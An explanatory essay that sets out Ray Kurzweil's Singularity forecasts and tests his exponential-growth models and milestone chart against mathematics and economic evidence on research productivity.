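# Kurzweil's Singularity thesis: from exponential growth in computing to the physical limits of matter and energy

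## What Kurzweil predicts and the terms it uses

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has argued since the 1980s that technology improves itself at an exponential rate, which will make machines far more intelligent than people. He developed an early machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, as well as music synthesizers and speech-recognition software, and later worked on language technology at Google. He is best known for predicting a "Singularity" in 2045, a period of technological change too fast for people without enhancement to follow. He also makes a less familiar prediction that within about two centuries, intelligence will use nearly all the matter and energy in and around the solar system for computation, and will then spread outward at close to the speed of light.

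### How the forecast developed

Kurzweil became interested in the future because he needed to time his inventions. An invention reaches the market years after work on it starts, so an inventor has to design for the conditions that will exist by then. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) compared this to surfing, where the rider has to catch the wave at the right moment. He started charting trends in computing and other technologies for this purpose, and then kept extending the charts further into the future.

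Kurzweil ended his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), by predicting that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. At the time he found it hard to see past that event, but he tried to in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). There he also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that people could not tell it from a human in a text conversation.

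Kurzweil (2001) then set out the general theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. Kurzweil included a small mathematical model of computing and followed its implications to an intelligence that fills its surroundings and then expands into space. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a second Edge talk, Kurzweil (2002) gave dates for that expansion. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) combined these arguments and made 2045 famous, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045. Other figures vary between texts, sometimes by a lot, so it matters which text a number comes from.

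### The six epochs

*The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information resides. In the first, physics and chemistry, information resides in the structure of atoms and molecules. In the second, biology, DNA stores a record of evolutionary experiments. In the third, brains, animals take in information through their senses and process it in their nervous systems. The fourth is technology, which humans could develop because they had both abstract thought and opposable thumbs. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before it to create something new, a pattern Kurzweil calls "indirection".

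The other two epochs are forecasts. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with human technology, and the Singularity begins. In the sixth, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises the matter it reaches. In an excerpt from the 2024 book at the bookseller Ex Libris, Kurzweil calls the result computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as densely as possible. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, a 2003 interview in What Is Enlightenment?, he described an expanding intelligence that absorbs all the matter and energy in its path.

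### The dates

Kurzweil predicts that human-level AI will come first, in 2029. In the 2005 chapter, he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that passed the Turing test by the end of that decade. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) predicted "strong AI" in 2029 and the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, a few years earlier.

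Kurzweil expects the Singularity sixteen years after a machine first equals a person. In the March 2001 talk he had placed it only "right before the middle" of the century. By the time of *The Singularity Is Near*, he had settled on 2045, based on a projection of how much computing power the world will be adding by then. He wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His theory includes the sixteen-year gap because the machine must first surpass people, gain access to its own design and go through ever faster rounds of improvement before it can transform everything.

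The next stage is saturation, the state in which nearly all matter and energy within reach is computing at close to its physical limit. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil said computation can grow inward, by using finer structures of matter, or outward, by using more matter. Inward growth eventually reaches structures so small that further progress becomes very hard, and computation then expands outward. He expected the Earth and solar system to be saturated "sometime in the 22nd century", with expansion beyond them under way within 200 years.

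Kurzweil also made a more extreme prediction, which he labelled a conjecture, that intelligence could fill the whole universe within 300 years if there is some way around the speed of light, perhaps through wormholes. He reasoned that computing capacity was growing by a factor of at least 1,000 per decade, and that thirty decades at that rate would multiply it by 10^90. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe holds on the order of 10^90 bits.

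Some of these dates conflict. In the questions and answers issued with the 2005 book, Kurzweil said that computing would reach its limits in the solar system "within this century". In the 2001 essay, he had said that computing would not come close to the limits this century, but that they would become an issue "within a couple of centuries". The later date is the fairer one to test because it is more cautious and appears in both the 2001 essay and the 2002 talk.

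Kurzweil has held to the two nearer dates, 2029 and 2045. On the radio programme Science Friday in 2024, he said he was sticking with 2045 and that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. In an October 2025 lecture at MIT, his old university, he predicted that tiny robots would connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s and that human intelligence would expand "a millionfold" by 2045, according to MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). That figure is hard to compare with the billionfold figure of 2005, which compared one year's new machine intelligence with that of all humanity. A Hungarian news report of September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, says he repeated both the 2029 date and the millionfold prediction. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*,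 reported his forecast that around 2032 medicine will begin to add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. These recent statements are about minds and bodies on Earth, so the 2024 book is still the latest source for the sixth epoch.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

"Singularity" and "intelligence explosion" often pass for the same idea. They have different authors and make different claims.

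The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good's argument depends on building one such machine, not on a long prior trend, and it gives no date for the explosion.

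Kurzweil's account includes the same loop, but it arrives late and continues an acceleration that he traces back through transistors and stone tools to DNA. He also does not expect one laboratory to start it. In the March 2001 talk, he described human-level machines as the result of thousands of small steps, each the next generation of some company's products. Good describes machines surpassing people, whereas Kurzweil expects the people who want to merge with the machines to do so. Someone could reject all of Kurzweil's curves and still expect Good's explosion, or accept the curves and doubt that self-redesign will ever lead to runaway improvement.

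Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "Singularity" in the 1980s and set out the idea in a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA organised. For Vinge the decisive event is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the old rules no longer hold. Readers usually associate him with the image of a horizon, beyond which people cannot predict a world run by minds that surpass their own. Kurzweil uses the same image but argues, in the questions and answers to his 2005 book, that people can still reason about what lies beyond the horizon, as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there. He needs this argument because his forecasts about the solar system in the 22nd century concern a time beyond the horizon, and on a strict reading of Vinge nobody can make such forecasts.

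In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value. Kurzweil's example is the function 1/x, which is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and grows without bound as x approaches zero. In the chapter at the Kurzweil Library, he says explicitly that his Singularity contains no such point. He expects growth to become so steep that it looks vertical to an unenhanced person, but the rates "remain finite".

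### Four kinds of growth

Much of the dispute over the forecast is about which curve technology is following. The table shows four quantities, each starting at 1, over six equal periods.

| Period (t) | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 | 6.4 |
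| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | 6 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 64 | about 9.2 × 10^18 | no finite value | 8.8 |

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. Here the factor is 2, so the quantity grows as 2^t, where t is the number of periods, and the doubling time stays constant.

In double exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially, so doubling times keep shrinking. The quantity in the table, 2^(2^t − 1), doubles once in the first period, twice in the second and four times in the third. Kurzweil claims that computing follows this pattern, but with doubling times that shrink much more slowly. In the 2001 essay, he reported that the computing speed a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of writing.

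Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. The table's example, 6/(6 − t), looks like the slowest-growing column almost to the end. Its first doubling takes three periods, the next takes one and a half, and the next takes three quarters, so infinitely many doublings fit within six periods. This halving of the doubling time with each doubling produces a true mathematical singularity. In double exponential growth, the doubling time halves with each period instead. Kurzweil's model is double exponential, so its values remain finite at every date, however large they become.

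An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. For example, 10/(1 + 9 × 2^−t) starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 10. After one period it reaches 1.8, while an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every period reaches 2. With a higher ceiling the two would stay close for longer, so early data are often not enough to distinguish them. Kurzweil accepts that any single technical approach, which he calls a "paradigm", follows an S-curve. Vacuum tubes did, and he expected integrated circuits to do the same. He holds that a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, so overall growth remains exponential.

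### Orders of magnitude and calculations per second

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or roughly three orders of magnitude, so something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. Kurzweil often illustrates this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asked an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after it. The full board comes to about 18 million trillion grains. In 2001 he estimated that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, which put them about halfway across the board.

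Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps). In the 2001 essay he estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 cps by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. For all of humanity, rounded up to ten billion people, the estimate was 2 × 10^26 cps. By 2005 he was using 10^16 cps for one brain. Price-performance is the number of cps that 1,000 inflation-adjusted dollars will buy. The 2001 model also projected that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the human race around 2049.

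What Kurzweil counts as a calculation varies. For the years from 2000 onward, he counted the simple operations of artificial neural connections, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than the operations of an ordinary processor. If capacity doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves a date by less than seven years. As long as exponential growth continues, even large disagreements about quantities have only a small effect on the predicted dates.

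### The thesis as six premises

The forecast does not stand or fall as one piece. The 2045 date needs only the claims about technology, computing and intelligence. The filling of the solar system also needs claims about physics and about how long growth can last. In order, Kurzweil's premises are these:

1. Technology speeds itself up. Each generation of tools helps people, and later machines, to build the next generation faster, so the rate of progress grows exponentially.
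2. Computing shows this acceleration and will continue to show it. Its price-performance has grown exponentially or faster through several paradigms, and new paradigms will replace those that run out.
3. Computation brings intelligence. Kurzweil calls hardware necessary but not sufficient. He expects researchers to supply the rest by working out the brain's methods, after which machines will match human intelligence and go on to exceed it.
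4. The physical limits of computation are very distant. Matter and energy can support many orders of magnitude more computation than anything in use, and Kurzweil says of the limits that "they're not very limiting".
5. Growth will nevertheless reach those limits locally within about two centuries, because exponential growth covers many orders of magnitude in few years. By then computation will be using nearly all the matter and energy in and around the solar system.
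6. Intelligence will then spread outward, converting the matter it meets, at a speed that soon approaches that of light. Kurzweil also draws on this premise to argue that no other technological civilisation is likely to exist.

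## Why technology is supposed to speed itself up

Kurzweil's first premise is that each generation of technology helps people produce the next one faster. Computing is his main example. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time Kurzweil (2004) restated the theory for Edge in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, they designed computers on workstations that worked out much of the detail, and automated factories built them. Hardly anyone disputes that this feedback exists, but people disagree about how strong it is. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and feedback produces exponential growth only if it is strong enough to make up for that.

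### The argument in words

According to the law of accelerating returns, an evolutionary process builds up "order", which Kurzweil defines as information that fits a purpose. For living things the purpose is survival, and for a program that evolves investment rules it is making money. More data or complexity does not necessarily mean more order. For example, a theory that replaces several older ones with something simpler increases order.

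Because each stage builds on the last, order grows exponentially, and so do the "returns" of the process, such as speed or value for money. Higher returns attract more investment, which makes the exponential rate itself rise. Every paradigm eventually reaches its limits, but people begin working on its replacement before then. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until smaller ones could no longer hold a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors already had a market in portable radios.

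The weak point is the step from feedback to exponential growth. Feedback means that a larger stock of knowledge makes new knowledge arrive faster, but exponential growth requires the rate of discovery to rise in proportion to the stock, so that doubling the stock doubles the rate. If doubling the stock raised the rate by only half, there would still be feedback, but growth would fall further and further behind an exponential. Kurzweil's verbal argument fits both cases, so the case for exponential growth depends largely on the equations he attached to it.

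### The 2001 model

Kurzweil put the equations in a sidebar to the 2001 essay. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. W is "world knowledge", meaning what people know about designing and building computers. He first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c1 × W

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because people use computers to work out how to build better ones. With dW/dt standing for the rate at which W changes over time, this is

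dW/dt = c2 × V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = kW, where k = c1 × c2. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, so W = W0 e^(kt), where W0 is the starting stock of knowledge and e is about 2.718. Computing power grows at the same exponential rate. The doubling time is 0.693/k, so if k is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years.

The 2001 version of this simple part has a small flaw. Kurzweil's second assumption defines knowledge as the running total of computing power, V, from time zero, with no starting stock. Taken literally, this keeps both at zero forever, because without knowledge there is no computing power to add any. He fixed this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, by including a starting stock of knowledge, W0.

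A constant doubling time did not match Kurzweil's data, in which it shrank from three years to one during the 20th century. He therefore added N, the amount of money spent on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(at). New knowledge now depends on the total amount of computing, which is spending multiplied by the power that each unit of money buys:

dW/dt = k e^(at) W

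Dividing both sides by W shows that the proportional growth rate of knowledge is k e^(at). It starts at k and then rises exponentially. Adding up this rate from time zero to time t gives the natural logarithm of W/W0, which comes to (k/a)(e^(at) − 1). Therefore

W = W0 exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

where exp[x] is another way of writing e^x. This is a true double exponential, because the exponent itself contains an exponential. The doubling time at any moment is half of what it was 0.693/a years earlier.

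In 2001 Kurzweil printed a different solution, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc t))^(Cd t), which he mistakenly called a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula simplifies to V = Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), whose exponent grows as the square of time rather than exponentially. The formula also does not solve the equation. Its growth rate starts at zero and rises linearly, whereas the equation requires one that starts at k and rises exponentially.

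The table shows how large the difference is in an invented case. In the last column, computing power at first doubles every four years, and the doubling time halves every fifty years. The constants in the other two columns are chosen so that all three curves agree after a century.

| Years | Doublings, plain exponential | Doublings, formula printed in 2001 | Doublings, true double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
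| 100 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 200 | 108 | 216 | 271 |
| 300 | 162 | 487 | 1,136 |

After two centuries the printed formula is 54 doublings short, which is a factor of about 2 × 10^16.

This mistake did not affect Kurzweil's dates, which he took from a separate curve fitted to data on past computers. That curve is a genuine double exponential. The 2005 appendix also gives the correct form of the solution.

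More seriously, the correct solution shows that all the extra acceleration comes from spending, N. Kurzweil's verbal argument is that spending rises because computing becomes more cost-effective, but in his equations it rises with time alone, regardless of computing power. If N instead rose in proportion to some power q of V, as the verbal argument suggests, dW/dt would be proportional to W^(1+q). For any q above zero, W would then reach infinity at a finite date, a kind of growth that Kurzweil rejects.

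### What happens if the feedback is weaker or stronger

The key assumption is that knowledge feeds back in exact proportion to itself. To test it, replace W with W^p, so that dW/dt = kW^p, and let W start at 1. When p is 1 this is Kurzweil's simple model. For any other p the solution is

W = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

If p is between 0 and 1, W eventually grows as a power of time. It grows as the square of time when p is 0.5, and as the fifth power when p is 0.8. This is polynomial growth, which any exponential eventually overtakes. If p is above 1, the quantity in square brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((p − 1)k), and W becomes infinite at that date.

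Every curve in the next table starts with the same growth rate, which would double a quantity every two years if it stayed constant.

| p | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 77 | about 760 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 1.1 | 70 | about 135,000 | infinite after 29 years |
| 2 | infinite after 2.9 years | – | – |

Small changes in p therefore matter a great deal, and just as much when the model again includes exponentially growing spending. If p is below 1, W eventually grows exponentially at a rate of a/(1 − p), however fast spending rises. If p is above 1, W still reaches infinity in finite time. W grows as a double exponential only if p is exactly 1. With p at 0.99, growth would look much the same for a few decades, but Kurzweil's forecast for the solar system covers two centuries, which is long enough for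 the difference to show.

There is no obvious reason why p should be 1. The exhaustion of easy discoveries lowers it, though discoveries may multiply one another's effects, which would raise it. Knowledge also has no natural unit, and choosing a different unit changes p. We can check p only for something measurable, such as computing power or the number of transistors on a chip.

### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil on infinity

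Kurzweil discussed the mathematics of the Singularity in a 2001 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had already set out equations for it in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so computing power V grows exponentially with knowledge W (V = e^W). For example, a discovery that makes chips ten per cent faster adds more speed when chips are already fast.

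Moravec first considered a fixed number of people working at a steady pace without help from computers. In this case, knowledge grows linearly and computing power grows exponentially. He identified this exponential growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This version has no feedback, but it produces the same exponential that Kurzweil explains by feedback. Exponential progress in computing is therefore not enough to show that technology is speeding itself up.

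Next Moravec supposed that computers create all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. Then, in convenient units of time, dW/dt = e^W. If W starts at zero, V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In terms of computing power alone, the equation is dV/dt = V², so p is 2.

Moravec's model differs from Kurzweil's simple model only in assuming that a discovery multiplies computing power instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Kurzweil calls his own version "conservative" because he agrees that innovations really multiply. His examples are a new type of circuit, a more efficient way of wiring chips, and pipelining, which lets a processor start one instruction before it has finished the last. In 2004 he wrote that innovation is "multiplicative, not additive", which is Moravec's assumption and leads to infinity. Kurzweil's conservative assumption therefore changes the type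 of curve, whereas such assumptions usually just give a smaller number on the same type of curve.

The same assumption is behind an argument that Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers become programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The argument works only if each doubling takes the same amount of research, however fast the computers already are. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent infinite speed, but he notes that present computers are so far from the physical limits that the world could change beyond recognition before computers reach them.

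In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil showed that any p above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity, but he rejected that outcome for two reasons. He argued that knowledge could hardly become infinite in a world where matter and energy seem to be finite, and that the trends so far match a double exponential. Finite matter and energy would also stop a double exponential, so only the match with the data could favour one curve over the other.

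Kurzweil also derived a double exponential from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, n². Kurzweil thought this was too high, because doubling the size of the internet makes it more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He preferred n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is a double exponential that stays finite. (The appendix gives the solution as exp(e^t). Starting from W = 1 it should be exp(e^t − 1), which is smaller by a constant factor.) With Metcalfe's n², the extra term would have been W², and knowledge would have become infinite in a finite time. Whether knowledge stays finite therefore depends on a choice between two rules of thumb about networks, which is a weak basis for such a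 large difference.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that a small change in feedback can separate finite growth from growth that becomes infinite in finite time. With an exponent slightly above 1, written as 1 + 1/n, growth becomes infinite at time n, so a larger n only delays the infinity. Growth at the rate W(1 + ln W) gives a double exponential, which stays finite, but squaring the term in brackets brings the infinity back. Kurzweil's curve is therefore possible, but only with feedback of almost exactly the right strength.

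### How much research Moore's law has needed

The best evidence on that strength comes from economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested an assumption common in theories of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant exponential rate. They wrote this as

growth rate of A = α × S

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α, research productivity, is constant. Kurzweil's second model has the same form, with spending on computation in place of research effort.

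Moore's law is a good test case because its output grew so steadily, at about 35 per cent a year from 1971. To measure the input, Bloom and colleagues started with the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. They used patents to estimate how much of the spending was relevant, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers. The resulting "effective number of researchers" is a measure of spending rather than a headcount. The OECD notes that readers from outside growth economics often miss this distinction.

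Research effort on chips rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. The factor varies with the spending included, from 8 on the narrowest measure for the whole industry to 352 for Intel and its competitor AMD alone, though Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept 18 as the main figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

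If Kurzweil's equation applied to chips, an 18-fold rise in effort would have made growth 18 times as fast, and chip density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014. Spending on computation is broader than spending on chip research, so this tests the form of the equation more than its exact content. But Kurzweil's own figures raise the same problem. The doubling time falls from three years to one, so the growth rate triples, and under his model spending should only have tripled too. The 2005 appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, and the world was certainly not spending a third of that in the era of mechanical calculators.

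Bloom and colleagues suggest a better equation, in which research productivity falls as technology advances:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With constant research effort, growth follows the W^p model with p equal to 1 − β. The study's estimate of β is 0.2 for Moore's law, so p is 0.8, and 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, so p is −2.4. Research productivity fell a little faster in semiconductors than in the whole economy, but chips improved so much more that productivity fell far less for each step of improvement. Chips have the lowest β of the technologies in the study that show diminishing returns. Even so, if research effort had stayed constant, chip density would have risen about 760-fold in forty years instead of a millionfold.

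When research effort grows exponentially, this equation settles into exponential growth at a constant rate, equal to the growth rate of research effort divided by β. For chips, that is 6.8 per cent divided by 0.2, or 34 per cent a year. The agreement with Moore's law does not independently confirm the model, because the economists calculated β from the same figures. Jones (2022), one of the four economists, applies the same relationship to the whole economy, where long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows. In models of this kind, exponentially rising resources are needed to sustain a single exponential, so they do not also produce the second one that Kurzweil attributes to them.

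Research effort would also have to keep rising. At 6.8 per cent a year it grows about 900-fold in a century, far more than human researchers could supply, so the argument depends heavily on whether machines can do the research. If effort rose in proportion to A, p would be 2 − β. With the figure for chips, p is 1.8 and A goes to infinity, while with the figure for the economy, p is −1.4 and A grows more slowly than a straight line.

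One objection to the study is that research may get harder within each field while new fields keep opening up, as electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed both. This is close to Kurzweil's view of paradigms. Bloom and colleagues anticipated the objection and looked at the US economy as a whole, where the effect of new fields should show up in the total. Research effort there rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. That is strong evidence against the idea that new fields generally offset the decline, but it doesn't rule out an exception in computing. The chip data cover only one of Kurzweil's paradigms, and a new one could in principle make improvements easy again for a time. In the medical data, research productivity for cancer similarly rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people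 for each published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

Measurement is another concern. Researchers may duplicate one another's work, so twice as many people produce less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues answer that research productivity would still fall if effort had grown only half as fast as they measured. Ideas borrowed from other industries would make chip research look more productive than it is. Missing data from the early years is a more serious risk because it would exaggerate the rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by including firms that have since disappeared.

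Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the comparison. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which make chips about 32 million times as dense as they were. The next doubling has to add 32 million times as many transistors to a given area as the first one did, so it seems unsurprising that it takes more researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher has become far more productive. This is a fair point about the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it. They define an idea as a proportional improvement, and they suggest that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Kurzweil's premise depends on that question, so the objection does not help him much. A value of 0.8 for p means that the feedback is strong, but not strong enough to sustain exponential growth by itself.

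Later work has mostly supported the finding. According to the website Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund extended it beyond the United States. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews further evidence and also finds that improvements take more and more research across a range of fields.

### Whether the resources run out

Critics often compare exponential growth to the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil answers that the resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded". One resource is the order that the process has already built up, since each stage provides better tools for the next. The other is the "chaos" of the surroundings, which supplies new options to choose from. In biology these options come from mutations and changing environments, and in technology from human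 ingenuity and changing markets.

Kurzweil is right that ideas, unlike grass, are not used up. A rabbit that eats grass leaves less for the others, whereas any number of engineers can use the same chip design at once. Economists call this nonrivalry, and Jones's theory of growth is built on it. But new ideas are not necessarily easy to find, and the chip industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep finding them at the same proportional rate. Having many options does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to test them.

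Critics have in mind resources like energy, materials and money, rather than order and chaos. Kurzweil's model includes money as N, which has to grow exponentially for the double exponential to appear. If computing takes two per cent of the world's economic output and its budget grows ten per cent a year faster than output, it would take all of that output after about 41 years. From then on, spending could grow only as fast as the economy.

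Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, applied the objection to electricity. He started from estimates that the internet used two per cent of the world's electricity, equivalent to the output of 30 nuclear power stations, and that stored data doubled every two years. He concluded that the internet would need all the world's electricity by about 2062 and that the Singularity was therefore out of reach with current technology.

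The arithmetic is inconsistent. Going from two per cent to 100 per cent takes fewer than six doublings, so if electricity use had grown in line with data, the crisis would have arrived around 2024. His figures of 990 power stations in 2045 and 1,500 in 2062 fit a different assumption, that the internet's electricity use rises by the output of 30 power stations every year. This linear growth has no clear connection to the exponential growth of data in the same model.

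Computers did not use up the world's electricity by 2024, because engineers kept finding ways to store and process more data with each unit of energy. Kurzweil has such improvements in mind when he counts order as a resource, and they are the best support for his answer because they make a limited supply of energy go much further. Lahoz-Beltra also allows for such gains, and expects that a new, more efficient kind of computer could put the Singularity back within reach.

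Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy eventually set a limit, so his claim that resources are relatively unbounded depends on how much computing a kilogram of matter and a joule of energy can support.

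## Has change in general been speeding up?

The figures on chip research cover one industry over about forty years, but Kurzweil claims that a single acceleration runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with technology continuing what biology began. If he is right, the forecast is based on four billion years of history as well as a century of computing. His main evidence is a chart of milestones.

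### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots a list of major events in the history of life and technology. It shows how many years ago each event happened against how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. In the version at The Kurzweil Library, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight diagonal line, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of continual acceleration.

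A diagonal line of this kind appears when the gap between each event and the next is the same fraction of the time remaining until some final date. If the fraction is one half, an event 1,000 years before the final date is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years before it. This is hyperbolic growth, the kind that Kurzweil rejects.

Exponential growth would look quite different. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the rate of "paradigm shift" was doubling every decade. If it had always done so, the rate a thousand years ago would have been about 10^30 times lower, and no milestones would have occurred between the Big Bang and then. A double exponential fits little better. Its doubling time halves at regular intervals, whereas on the chart the halving takes more than a billion years at one end and a few decades at the other.

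An objection from the historian Michael Bess shows how easily people confuse the two curves. Kurzweil had written that the 20th century's progress amounted to about twenty years at the rate of 2000, and that the world would make as much progress again in fourteen years, and then again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess kept halving these times. After fifteen rounds, less than thirty years in all, a century's worth of change would take about eight hours, which he considers absurd. But repeated halving is hyperbolic, so his objection works against the curve in the chart but not against Kurzweil's stated rule that the rate doubles every decade. Under that rule, the first three rounds take about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years. The fifteenth takes eleven months and ends around 2045, which is extremely fast but not absurd in the way Bess describes.

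### Lists that favour recent events

The way Kurzweil builds the chart also pushes the points towards a diagonal. The gap between one event and the next cannot be longer than the time from the first event to the present, because the next event is also in the past. The gap is much shorter only if the two events happened close together relative to their age. On axes that cover ten orders of magnitude, a gap of a third of the time before the present and a gap of nine tenths both look as if they are on the line. Anyone who picks a few events from each timescale will therefore get a nearly straight line, whatever the true pace of change.

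In an imaginary village, one notable event has happened every year for a thousand years. The pace has never changed, but the village chronicler knows more about recent events and lists these eight.

| Event | Years ago | Years to next event | Gap as a share of time before present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church founded | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Plague | 400 | 250 | 63% |
| Great fire | 150 | 80 | 53% |
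| Railway station | 70 | 40 | 57% |
| New school | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| New bridge | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Flood | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| First bus route | 2 | – | – |

On Kurzweil's axes these points form a straight line, and the village seems to be heading for a singularity this year. A chronicler who chose events the same way four centuries ago would have drawn a similar line ending in his own year. A complete list would have given a flat line at one year, so the chart can show a steady pace only if the compiler leaves nothing out.

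In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years shrink exponentially and seem to reach zero within a few decades. Counting back from that end point in lifetimes of roughly eighty years, he placed the spread of modern humans from Africa at 2^9 lifetimes and the first civilisations and writing at 2^6. But in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) he questioned his own pattern, suggesting that people and history books may give equal space to exponentially longer stretches of time as they look further back. Events would then always seem to be accelerating, which might explain why people have so often predicted that the end was near.

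In 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart to the present and concluded that the Singularity should already have been imminent, not forty years away. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, and that exponential growth needs a linear time axis. He is right about the time axis, but that means the straight line on his own chart is not evidence of exponential growth and cannot support a date. Kevin Kelly argued in his online book The Technium that a chart like this puts the singularity at "now" whenever someone draws it. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated that his Singularity is not a point of infinity, which doesn't address Kelly's objection to the chart.

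### Pooling fifteen lists

Kurzweil's better reply is that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plotted fifteen lists together, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more widely, but the trend is the same. He then showed a cleaner plot of 28 "canonical milestones", which the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had made by grouping similar events from thirteen lists.

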